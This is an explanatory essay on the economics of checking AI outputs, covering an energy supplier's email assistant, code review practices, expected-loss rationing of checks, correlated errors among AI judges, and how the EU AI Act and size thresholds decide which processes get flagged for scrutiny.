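# How the cost of checking AI outputs decides what gets checked and what gets through

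## What checking means and why it is rationed

Checking means comparing a piece of work with something independent of it, such as a source document, a test, a reviewer's judgement or a signed record of where a file came from. A language model can write a letter or a block of code in seconds for very little money, but a person still needs minutes or hours to check whether the letter is accurate or the code is safe. Organisations therefore check some AI outputs and release the rest unchecked. This raises the questions of how they choose what to check, and whether mistakes and abuse then gather in the unchecked outputs. Auditors, fraud investigators and content moderators faced both questions long before language models existed.

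### An energy supplier's letters and code

In July 2026, the British gas and electricity supplier Octopus Energy (2026) described a three-month trial of Arlo, an AI assistant that replies to customers' emails about tariff renewals, payment dates and account details. Arlo handled around 8,000 emails a week, 4% of everything customers sent the company in the UK. Vulnerable customers, sensitive cases and complex complaints always go to experienced staff.

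Octopus Energy's AI assistant, Arlo, appears to send replies to customers without a person reading them first. In a sample exchange published in August in the company's *How Arlo, our AI assistant, is helping our humans help you*, a customer asks which tariffs they are on and gets an answer within a minute, with unit rates to the hundredth of a penny. That leaves little time for anyone to read the reply before it is sent. The company says staff are "keeping an eye on" the messages but doesn't say how many they read.

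An older tool, Magic Ink, instead drafted replies for staff to send, according to techUK's *AI Adoption Case Study* (2024). About 35% of customer emails went out with its help. It cited sources for the facts it had verified and highlighted text it could not verify. The company trained staff to review every draft closely, and about a third of the drafts needed little or no change.

Software gets stricter checks. Kraken, a software company that recently split from the Octopus group, built Magic Ink and worked with Octopus's own tech team on Arlo. It uses AI to write and test code. According to Kraken's *How we ship 2026* (2026), a second human must review every change, whoever or whatever wrote it, and more than 100,000 automated tests run against every merge into the main codebase. For images, the nearest comparison is EECA, New Zealand's energy efficiency agency, where several members of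 staff approve each AI-made image before use. EECA does not use AI to make images of people at all.

A *check* is any step that compares an output with something independent of it. For example, an Octopus specialist checks Arlo's email by comparing the tariff in it with the one in the customer's account. Asking Arlo whether it is sure barely qualifies, since the second answer comes from the same model with the same blind spots. Using a different model helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports MIT researcher Christian Catalini's warning that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both systems share the same assumptions.

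A *channel* is a route by which outputs reach the people they affect. Arlo's emails are one channel, emails from staff another, Kraken's code repository a third. A *flagged process* is one that somebody has marked in advance as critical and that therefore receives checks, as Octopus has marked complex complaints. (Here the flag does more than add a check. It keeps Arlo out and puts a person in its place.)

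*Coverage* is the share of items in a channel that anyone checks, and the *detection rate* is the share of bad items that a check catches. An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose 2% of Arlo's 8,000 weekly emails, or 160, contain an error. Staff read 400 emails picked at random, a coverage of 5%, and spot 80% of the errors in them. They catch 160 × 0.05 × 0.8, or about six errors a week, and about 154 reach customers. If staff instead skimmed every email and spotted only 30% of the errors, they would catch 48 and miss 112. An outsider who doesn't know the detection rate therefore learns rather little from a rule that a human reviews everything. Kraken likewise warns that in its own work, plausible code can pass a quick read and hide subtle bugs.

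### Facts, code and origins

The question determines what the checker compares an output with. In fact verification, the question is whether a statement is true. If Arlo writes that a customer pays 21.23p per kilowatt-hour, the account record shows whether that is correct.

A code reviewer checks whether a program does what it should and nothing else. Ruling out unwanted behavior is the harder part. A test can confirm that a billing program produces the right total for a known customer, but nobody can write a test for every unwanted thing the program might do, such as showing one customer's data to another. To find such problems, a reviewer has to read the code and understand its purpose.

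Provenance analysis means checking where a file came from and whether anyone altered it. For example, Microsoft published on its documentation site an AI-made copy of a diagram that the engineer Vincent Driessen drew in 2010. Arrows were missing or pointed the wrong way, and one label read "continvoucly morged". Readers recognised the original and wrote to Driessen, and Microsoft took the image down, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Microsoft uses plagiarized AI slop flowchart to explain how GitHub works*. Any proofreader could have caught the misspelling, but catching the copying required knowledge of the original. A copy without errors would have passed every fact check, even though it was still someone else's work.

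### What a check costs

The most obvious constraint on checking is expert time. The University of Hong Kong's *The Verification Shift* (2026) says experienced employees with proven judgement are scarce, and a checker has to understand the work well enough to challenge it. Firms are tempted to give the task to someone junior or treat it as a routine click, and reviewers paid mainly for speed tend to approve work too readily. The software company Rewind merges about forty code changes a day. Its *Review is the bottleneck now* complains that a corrected typo and a change to the barrier between customers' data competed for the same senior engineer's attention.

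Octopus Energy says the questions Arlo handles would usually take a specialist a couple of minutes. At two minutes each, 8,000 emails a week come to about 267 hours, or roughly seven full-time jobs. If a specialist needed one minute to check each of Arlo's replies against the account, checking would use up half the time saved. One minute is a guess, but probably a reasonable one, since looking up the account must be a good part of the work of writing a reply.

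One person's check does not necessarily spare the next person the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. An organisation that skips a check to save money may leave that work to everyone who uses the output later.

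Delay is harder to budget for. Arlo replies at night and at weekends, but a reply that needs a specialist's approval may have to wait until morning. Kraken releases new versions to a few of its live systems first and watches for trouble before continuing. It considers the added latency a real drawback and keeps reconsidering whether the safety is worth it. Checks don't have to use up all the time that AI saves, though. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that AI had cut the production cycle for its marketing images from six weeks to seven days, including checks for brand, image quality and legal compliance. Finextra carried the statement in *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%*.

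When a machine does the checking, the bill comes in computing. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) gives measurements for coding agents, programs in which a language model works through a software task step by step. Checking every step made a run cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked run when the agent's own model did the checking, and 2.1 to 2.3 times as much when a small model on local hardware did it. Some of the money can come back, because an agent that avoids bad steps may finish sooner. With checks on 15% of steps, and under one set of assumptions about prices, a run had to become 22% shorter to break even if the agent's model checked itself, and 10% shorter if the checker added no charge of its own. The largest reductions in practice were 17% for one model and 19% for another. So on these figures self-checking did not pay for itself even at one step in seven, whereas the local checker could.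 (This counts only the computing bill. A firm might gladly pay double to avoid a serious bug.)

Checks also raise false alarms, which hold up good items. Some of Kraken's tests are "flakey", meaning that they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong with the code. With 100,000 tests, about one good change in ten would hit a false alarm even if each test failed spuriously only once in a million runs. Email filters can also raise many false alarms, because good emails vastly outnumber bad ones. Suppose a filter is added to the earlier example of 8,000 emails, 160 of them with errors, and it stops 80% of the bad emails and 5% of the good ones. It would hold back 128 bad emails and 392 good ones, so about three out of four that staff open to investigate would be fine.

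An automatic check can create work for people as well as save it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Copilot code review* guidance covers an AI tool that comments on code changes. It tells developers to judge whether each comment applies, and it keeps human review, security review and testing in place.

### Why the output is cheap and the check is dear

A language model produces text that looks right, and the text costs about the same to produce whether or not it is right. The checker has to bring in whatever the model may have lacked, such as the account record, the purpose of the program or the original diagram. Misspellings showed that something was wrong with Microsoft's diagram, but the code that worries Kraken's engineers has no such obvious signs. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between the cost of production and the cost of checking to widen,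 because computing power keeps lowering the first while slow feedback and scarce expertise keep the second high.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and by their *verifiability*, a number between 0 and 1 for how fully a machine can check the result. Routine bug fixes are familiar and easy to test, so human effort stays roughly constant as the amount of work grows. Standard reports and boilerplate prose are just as familiar, but a person must read them, so human effort grows in proportion to the amount of work. Frontier research and product strategy are the hardest cases, because people have to work out what they want as well as judge the results, and they would still have to work out what they want even if a machine could check everything.

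Customer emails fall into more than one of these categories. Software can compare a quoted tariff with the billing database, and Magic Ink's annotations were a step in that direction. But a database lookup can't show whether the reply suits the customer. Somebody who asks about a tariff because their last bill frightened them, for example, needs more than the unit rate.

Some work is harder to produce than to check. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check every step. People still have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant.

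### The argument in five premises

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) says that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to check the results, so work ends up waiting to be reviewed instead of waiting to be written. Because no firm will hire reviewers without limit, it says, firms will probably automate the evidence for low-risk changes and keep human attention for high-risk ones. This is rationing, and Octopus does something similar with its emails. The argument that this is worrying has five premises.

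1. Checks are costly.
2. Organisations therefore send them where they expect the largest loss.
3. That expectation rests on labels that somebody fixed earlier.
4. Errors and abuse then collect in the channels without checks.
5. The organisation does not see this happen, because its evidence comes from the items it checked.

A hypothetical case shows how they fit together. Octopus cannot afford to have specialists read everything, so it keeps them for complaints and vulnerable customers. Somebody decided beforehand that tariff questions are routine. Suppose Arlo then starts misquoting one tariff. No specialist reads those replies, and the most convenient evidence about them is the customer satisfaction score, which in the trial was 76%, against 72% for comparable replies from staff. But that score may not reveal the error, because customers may be satisfied with a prompt, polite reply that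 quotes the wrong rate.

Every step of the argument is necessary. Rationing checks is just sensible management if errors and abuse do not collect in the unchecked channels, and if they do but the organisation notices, it can move its checks there.

Each step in this reasoning can fail. Some checks cost almost nothing once a firm has built them, so the firm has little reason to ration them. Firms may also decide what to check on grounds other than expected loss. Kraken requires human review even for harmless changes. At Klarna, where customers had complained about the lack of human support after the company introduced an AI chatbot, cost seems to have weighed too heavily, as the chief executive admitted in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025). Labels need not be fixed in advance either. Arlo passes an email to a specialist when a question looks too complex, so part of the sorting depends on the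 message itself rather than on a category set months before.

Errors and abuse would collect in unchecked channels for different reasons. A model's mistakes stay in emails that nobody reads because nobody removes them, while a fraudster may well seek out unchecked channels. Whether fraudsters do this, and how much the move costs them, are empirical questions, and the answers for payment cards may not hold for code repositories.

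Organisations also hear about errors from people outside their own checks. Arlo's customers can reply to reach a human, and outside readers publicly criticised Microsoft over its diagram. This feedback works well for catching a garbled label that anyone can see, but much less well for catching a wrong unit rate that no customer thinks to question.

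## How a limited checking budget is spent

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its price. Suppose an output contains an error with probability *p*, an error that gets through costs *L*, and a check costs *c* and detects a share *d* of errors. If nobody checks the output, the organisation expects to lose *p* × *L*. If somebody does, it pays *c* and still expects to lose *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because some errors slip past the checker. The check therefore saves money when

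*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In words, the error probability times the detection rate times the loss has to exceed the price of the check.

### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a company releases 10,000 AI outputs a day. It has flagged 500 of them because an error in any one would cost $10,000. An error in any of the other 9,500 would cost $200. In both groups, 2% of outputs contain an error. Each check costs $10, and checks detect 80% of errors.

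| Per day, in dollars where money | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 500 | 9,500 |
| Errors | 10 | 190 |
| Expected loss with no checks | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| Loss that one check prevents on average | 160 | 3.20 |
| Price of one check | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss if the company follows the rule | 20,000 | 38,000 |

The company should check only the flagged outputs. Checking them costs 5,000 dollars a day and prevents losses of 80,000 dollars, while checking the rest would cost 95,000 dollars and prevent losses of 30,400 dollars.

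Before any checks, the unflagged outputs account for $38,000 of the $138,000 expected loss, or 28%. After the checks, they account for $38,000 of $58,000, or 66%. Their share rose only because the checks reduced losses from the flagged outputs. The model makes the same errors as before, and fraudsters have not switched to unchecked routes. So if a company finds that most of its losses come from places it doesn't check, that alone is not evidence that errors or abuse have moved there, because sensible rationing of checks produces the same pattern.

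Under this rule, the company would also leave unflagged outputs unchecked even if their error rate tripled. A check on one pays for itself only when *p* × 0.8 × 200 exceeds 10, which requires an error rate above 6.25%. At 6.25%, the daily loss on unflagged outputs would have risen from 38,000 to 118,750 dollars, more than the flagged outputs would have cost with no checks at all. The company may not notice the rise, because measuring an error rate takes checks. This is one argument for checking a few items at random.

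A shortage of reviewers makes the rationing harsher. Suppose the company has only enough reviewers for 400 checks a day, so 100 flagged outputs go unchecked. Moving one check from a flagged output to an unflagged one now gives up 160 dollars of prevented loss. But a check on an unflagged output can prevent at most 0.8 × 200 = 160 dollars, even if every unflagged output is wrong. Until the company hires more reviewers, no error rate in the unflagged group would justify moving a check there.

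The example does leave something out. It treats every error as separate, whereas software tends to repeat itself. If a model misquotes one tariff, it may do so in hundreds of emails. A check that exposes the fault before fifty of them go out prevents 10,000 dollars of loss, as much as catching an error in a flagged output. Counting item by item probably undervalues checks on AI work for this reason. (It errs the other way too, by assuming that a caught error costs nothing to fix.)

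### Who bears the loss

A company that applies the rule will normally count only the losses that fall on itself, which are its *liability*. Suppose an unflagged error costs the company 200 dollars in refunds and staff time, and costs the customer another 600 that the company never pays. A check then prevents an average loss of 12.80 dollars, which is more than the check costs, but the company skips it because only 3.20 of that loss would be its own.

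A company with low liability may also stop checking the flagged outputs. If it bears 5% of each 10,000-dollar loss, a check saves it 8 dollars on average and costs 10. Dropping these checks leaves the company 1,000 dollars a day better off, but lets through errors that cause 80,000 dollars a day in losses, of which other people bear 76,000.

Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, from February 2026, models a whole economy in which every task has a cost to automate and a cost to check. The cost to automate falls as computing power grows. The cost to check is the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the output was right and divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, but a venture capital investment may take years to go wrong. Whoever approved it remains responsible throughout, and the model counts that wait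 as part of the cost of checking. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can foresee some outcomes, but experts also charge more. If wages rise faster than experience, checking becomes more expensive when a more experienced person does it.

Companies automate a task when the AI costs less than the wage, and they check the result when checking costs less than their *checking budget*, the most they are willing to pay for it. These two conditions divide work into four regimes.

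| | Check costs less than the budget | Check costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody pays to check it |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and checking it costs too much |

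The unflagged outputs in the example fall in the Runaway Risk Zone because checking one costs $10 and is worth $3.20. The name somewhat overstates the danger here, since leaving them unchecked is the right decision when the error rate is 2% and the company bears the full loss. The name fits better where the company pays for little of the damage or where nobody would notice the error rate rising.

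How large the budget should be depends on liability. In the model, a company picks the budget *B* that minimises its spending on checks plus what it must pay for errors in unchecked work. At the best budget, the cost of spending slightly more equals the liability this would save. In slightly simplified notation,

*C*′(*B*) = *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × *N* × *s*′(*B*)

The left side is the cost of a small increase in the budget. On the right, *ℓ* is the liability the company faces, *N* is the amount of AI work it deploys, and *τ* measures how well that work matches what people wanted, so 1 − *τ* serves as an error rate. The last term, *s*′(*B*), is the extra share of the work that the increase makes affordable to check. The equation applies the rule for a single check to a whole budget. When *ℓ* falls, the right side shrinks, and the company cuts its budget until the two sides match. With no liability,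 the budget falls to the feasible minimum. The budget also shrinks as AI gets better and grows with the amount of AI work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu put no numbers into this equation. Suppose a company with no checks would have to pay 100,000 dollars a day for errors, and every 5,000 dollars spent on checking halves the remaining loss. The company would then minimize its combined cost of checking and errors by spending about 19,000 dollars a day on checking. Each halving of its liability lowers that budget by 5,000 dollars, and if it bears only about 7% of the original loss or less, its best budget is zero.

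The paper is theoretical, and nobody has estimated its budgets, waiting times or liabilities from data. It leaves the full formal treatment of this part to a later version. It gives a reason to expect less checking where liability is low, but no way to tell how much less. In its equations, better logs and monitoring reveal the truth sooner and so make checks easier, although MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the work, describes the time a person needs for a check as "fixed by biology".

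Contracts can also shift liability. The paper predicts that some AI vendors will sell an insured outcome, promising to pay if their agent gets the work wrong. Such a vendor would have a strong reason to check the work and might do so more cheaply than its customers could. The paper also argues that when rules leave each company with only part of the harm, each will tend to wait for another to invest in checking, since others can use the tools and precedents that investment produces.

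### The worker's own calculation

A company may decide that every AI draft needs a check, but a worker has to make the effort to check it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker weighs rewards and penalties against effort. The employer sees only the result, and cares more about it and less about the effort than the worker does.

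Workers in the model differ in how good they are at finding the AI's errors (*α*) and how efficiently they do the task by hand (*β*). In the default example, the worker gains 8 points for success and loses 6 for failure, a difference of 14. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Manual work takes 5 × (1 − *β*) points of effort, and checking with full effort takes 1.

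Giving the task to the AI without checking the result lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 points for the worker, but saves 5 × (1 − *β*) points of effort. The loss and the saving are equal at *β* = 0.72. Workers with a lower *β* do better by giving the task to the AI, even if they never check the result. Workers with a higher *β* do the task by hand, unless they are good enough at checking that using a checked draft is better.

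Whether a worker who uses the AI also checks it depends on *α*. Take a worker with *β* = 0.5, for whom manual work takes effort equal to 2.5 points. If this worker finds an error, they can redo the task, which is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 points. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and in this example the first bit of checking finds errors at a rate of 2*α* per unit of effort. The expected gain is therefore 0.35 × 8 × 2*α* = 5.6*α* points per unit of effort, and each unit takes away 1 point. Checking is worthwhile only if *α* exceeds 1/5.6, or about 0.18.

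Below 0.18, the worker passes on the AI's output unread. Compared with manual work, this leaves the worker 1.1 points better off and the employer about 1.85 points worse off. Even a diligent worker who doesn't overrate the AI is better off skipping the check if they find few errors per hour and bear only part of the damage.

Liability also affects how many workers check. If a worker lost 2 points for a failure instead of 6, the threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.29, and more workers would stop checking. An employer who can observe effort could reward it directly, and a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort would lower the threshold to 0.14. In practice, though, employers can often observe only time or clicks.

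Checking effort can also jump. If *α* is just above 0.35, a more efficient worker, with *β* = 0.8, uses the AI and puts about three-quarters of full effort into checking it. If *α* is just below 0.35, the same worker goes back to manual work, so checking effort is zero because there is no AI output to check. At the 0.18 threshold, where the alternative is unchecked AI, effort falls gradually to zero. The harmful jump is at *β* = 0.72, where a worker who is poor at checking switches from manual work straight to unchecked AI, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

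A better AI can trigger that switch. When the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the threshold for *β* rises from 0.72 to 0.86. A worker with *β* = 0.8 who is poor at checking then goes from doing the task by hand, and succeeding 75% of the time, to relying on the AI and succeeding 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues find such losses only for some combinations of abilities, and workers who check well gain from having the AI.

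The paper applies the model to real data once, using chest X-rays. Working alone, one clinician agreed with expert labels on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, taking about a third less time than without it. This is consistent with a worker trading accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases is far too small to prove it. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model's parameters, not as a test of the model.

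### A cheap filter before an expensive check

So far, every check on the company's 10,000 outputs has cost 10 dollars. Many organisations instead run a cheap automatic filter over every output and send only the doubtful ones to a person. This can reverse the conclusion about the unflagged outputs.

Suppose the company uses a filter like the one in the earlier email example, which stops 80% of bad items and 5% of good ones, at ten cents per output. Running it on the 9,500 unflagged outputs costs 950 dollars and sends about 618 of them to reviewers. Of those, 152 contain errors, or about 25%, well above the 6.25% at which a 10-dollar check pays for itself. The reviewers cost about 6,200 dollars and catch 122 errors that would have cost 24,300. After paying for the filter and the reviewers, the company saves about 17,200 dollars a day, and the remaining loss on unflagged outputs falls from 38,000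 dollars to under 14,000.

The filter doesn't have to be this good. At an error rate of 2%, there are 49 good outputs for every bad one, and at 6.25% there are 15. A filter that costs almost nothing is therefore useful if the outputs it flags include at most 15 good ones for every bad one. To achieve this, it must be at least 3.3 times as likely to flag a bad output as a good one. Software that compares a quoted tariff with the billing database should manage that easily.

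An AI reviewer may not be selective enough to serve as the filter. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked current coding models whether finished code was correct, and the answers were right 53% of the time. The models accepted or rejected finished work almost indiscriminately. The example requires a filter that flags bad outputs 3.3 times as readily as good ones, and these models fall far short of that, so sending the outputs they reject to a 10-dollar check would not be worth the money.

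Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies *cascades*, in which a cheap model passes the questions on which it has low confidence to a stronger one. Chen proves that if the score used to choose these questions does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the cascade does no better than passing questions on at random, so the filter adds nothing.

A good filter leaves a different problem. The 38 errors it misses in the example look fine to the filter, and no person ever reads them. If they are random slips, this hardly matters. If they all come from one kind of mistake that the filter cannot see, that mistake will continue until somebody outside complains. (Somebody who intends harm can also probe a fixed filter to find out what it lets through.)

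### When one AI checks another

AI checks are so cheap that they can miss many errors and still be worth running. A check that costs $0.10 and catches 40% of the errors in unflagged outputs prevents $1.60 of loss on average. But it is hard to know how many errors a check catches, because the model doing the checking may miss the same errors that the model being checked makes.

Take two AI checkers that each miss 40% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors, and about 30 of the 190 errors in the unflagged outputs survive. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the case where mistakes coincide. If the checkers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

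*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) × √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent, and 1 if two equally good checkers always fail together.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation for 15 openly available models judging true and false statements. In one version of the test, which read the judgement from a model's internal activity instead of its answer, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. With those values, about 47 and 42 errors respectively would survive in the example instead of 30, which is still far fewer than 190. Correlation increases the share of missed errors by a larger factor when the checkers are good. If they miss 10% and 5% of errors, a correlation of 0.26 raises the share that both miss from 0.5% to 2.2%.

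Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps little. In the same tests, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, while pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The accuracy of each checker mattered about as much as the correlation between the checkers, so a company may do better with a more accurate checker than with one from a different family. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence that a statement is true, since up to 37% of the statements both accepted were false, depending on the models and statements.

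Larger panels have the same limit. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a minority of the shortfall.

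Other studies report similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove their shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to label products for online shops, and they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

A panel can still be useful, because a company often doesn't know in advance which model is best for its work, and a panel protects it from picking a poor one. But a panel doesn't always beat its best member. The one in *SynthAVE* did, while Kohli's did no better than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

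Better models will make fewer errors, but they may more often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to be wrong in the same way more often. In mid-2026, Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. That is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models had predicted. Voting among those models can't produce the right answer to a problem they all got wrong. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key, which would make correct answers look wrong.

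*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats AI checks as a trap because they make more work look affordable to check, while a penalty for correlated errors lowers the real quality. The paper assumes that this penalty is very large, but the measurements suggest that it varies a lot and that cheap AI checks are often still worth buying. The danger is in treating two AI approvals as independent and cutting human checks accordingly.

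*Broken by Default* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It took 89 pieces of AI-written code that an automated prover had shown to be insecure, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security flaws. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. This is hard to compare with Cuadron and Gupta's test, where reviewers did about as well as chance, because every piece in this set was faulty and a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100%. The models also knew what kind of fault to look for, which may make this a fairer test of how companies could use them.

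Using a second model as a reviewer sometimes catches more errors too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%. However, two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was also small and had a single author.

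Information from outside the models avoids the problem of shared errors. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when, after each failed request, they received a message saying only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code. The message came from hidden tests that the agents could not run.

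## How a process comes to be marked as critical

The company in the example knew exactly which 500 of its 10,000 daily outputs would cost $10,000 if they were wrong. Few organisations know this, so they often mark processes as critical on weaker evidence, such as past losses, a legal category, a size threshold, or the current concerns of the public and regulators.

### Past losses

The simplest approach is to flag whatever has gone wrong before. This works badly for rare losses, though it works for frequent ones, because a company that pays thousands of refunds a week soon learns which kinds go wrong. Suppose ten processes each cause a serious loss once in ten years on average, and the company flags those that caused one in the last three years. Each process has a 74% chance of having caused no serious loss in that time, so the company will typically flag two or three and miss seven or eight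 that are just as dangerous.

New AI systems have hardly any track record. In a three-month trial like Arlo's, a failure that happens once in ten years has about a 2.5% chance of occurring. The company could use the loss record of the staff who used to do the work, but a model may fail at things that staff rarely get wrong.

### A legal category

A law can flag a use of AI before it has harmed anyone. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sorts AI systems into four classes, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing, draws as a pyramid. The Act prohibits the practices at the top. Below them come high-risk systems, then systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act leaves the rest unregulated. (General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules based on their capabilities.)

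An AI system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself the product, and EU law requires an independent assessment of that product. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. An assistant like Arlo at a German energy supplier would probably be subject only to transparency rules, whereas AI that keeps the gas network safe would be on the list.

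Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, document how the system works and make it keep logs. The system must be accurate and secure enough for its purpose, and its design must let people oversee it. Before selling it, providers must complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check against these requirements. They carry out this assessment themselves for almost every use on the list, and outside assessors have a role only for biometric systems.

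A listed use is exempt from the label under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The exemption is for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. For example, software that converts job applications into a common format could qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which rules out software that ranks the applicants.

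The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning, show it to national authorities if they ask, and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the database entry but shortened it. Providers no longer have to include a summary of why they consider the system harmless, so outsiders can see that a provider has claimed the exemption but not why.

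The amendment also changed the dates.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| New prohibitions on sexual images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |

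A company can therefore sell software for ranking job applicants in the EU today without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time.

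### A size threshold

A threshold is easier to apply than a legal category because it needs only a number. Payment rules, for instance, exempt some small card payments from an extra identity check. But anyone who can influence the number can keep it below the threshold.

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Firms on either side of this threshold pay the same taxes and file the same paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. Any difference in firms' behaviour at the threshold should therefore reflect the closer monitoring. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, used the accounts of 285,570 firms with reported revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They counted the firms in narrow revenue bands and fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold to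 estimate how many firms each band would contain without the threshold.

More firms than expected reported revenue just below €6 million, and fewer than expected reported between €6 million and about €6.5 million. The excess below the line equalled the number of firms normally found in a €94,000-wide band of revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez interpret this as an average cut in reported revenue of €94,000, or 1.6%, among firms near the line. The researchers' figures imply that about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the line stayed there. The firms that moved below it cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

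The accounts suggest false reporting, though some of these firms may really have sold less. Just above the line, spending on materials drops from almost 80% of revenue to 78%, while wages rise from 10% to 11%. We would expect this pattern if firms below the line were inflating their material costs and paying some wages off the books. Simply producing less to stay below the line would not create it. Firms also seem to have cared more about the auditors than about the tax rate, because they did not crowd below a different revenue limit that would have lowered their corporate tax rate by five percentage points.

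Crowding was about twice as strong among metal manufacturers and other firms that sell mainly to businesses as among restaurants and shops. Business customers record what they buy, so an auditor can check the seller's accounts against theirs, but diners rarely keep their receipts. In the terms used for AI checks, firms avoided the flag most where it led to checks with a high detection rate.

A company that required a second reviewer only for large code changes might see something similar, since a programmer can split one large change into several small ones.

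### Public attention

The amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if they can foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union cites the spread of "nudification" apps and an "urgent need" for a ban. The ban took effect just over four months after the amendment was published, while the high-risk rules will not apply to recruitment software, listed as high-risk since 2024, until the end of 2027.

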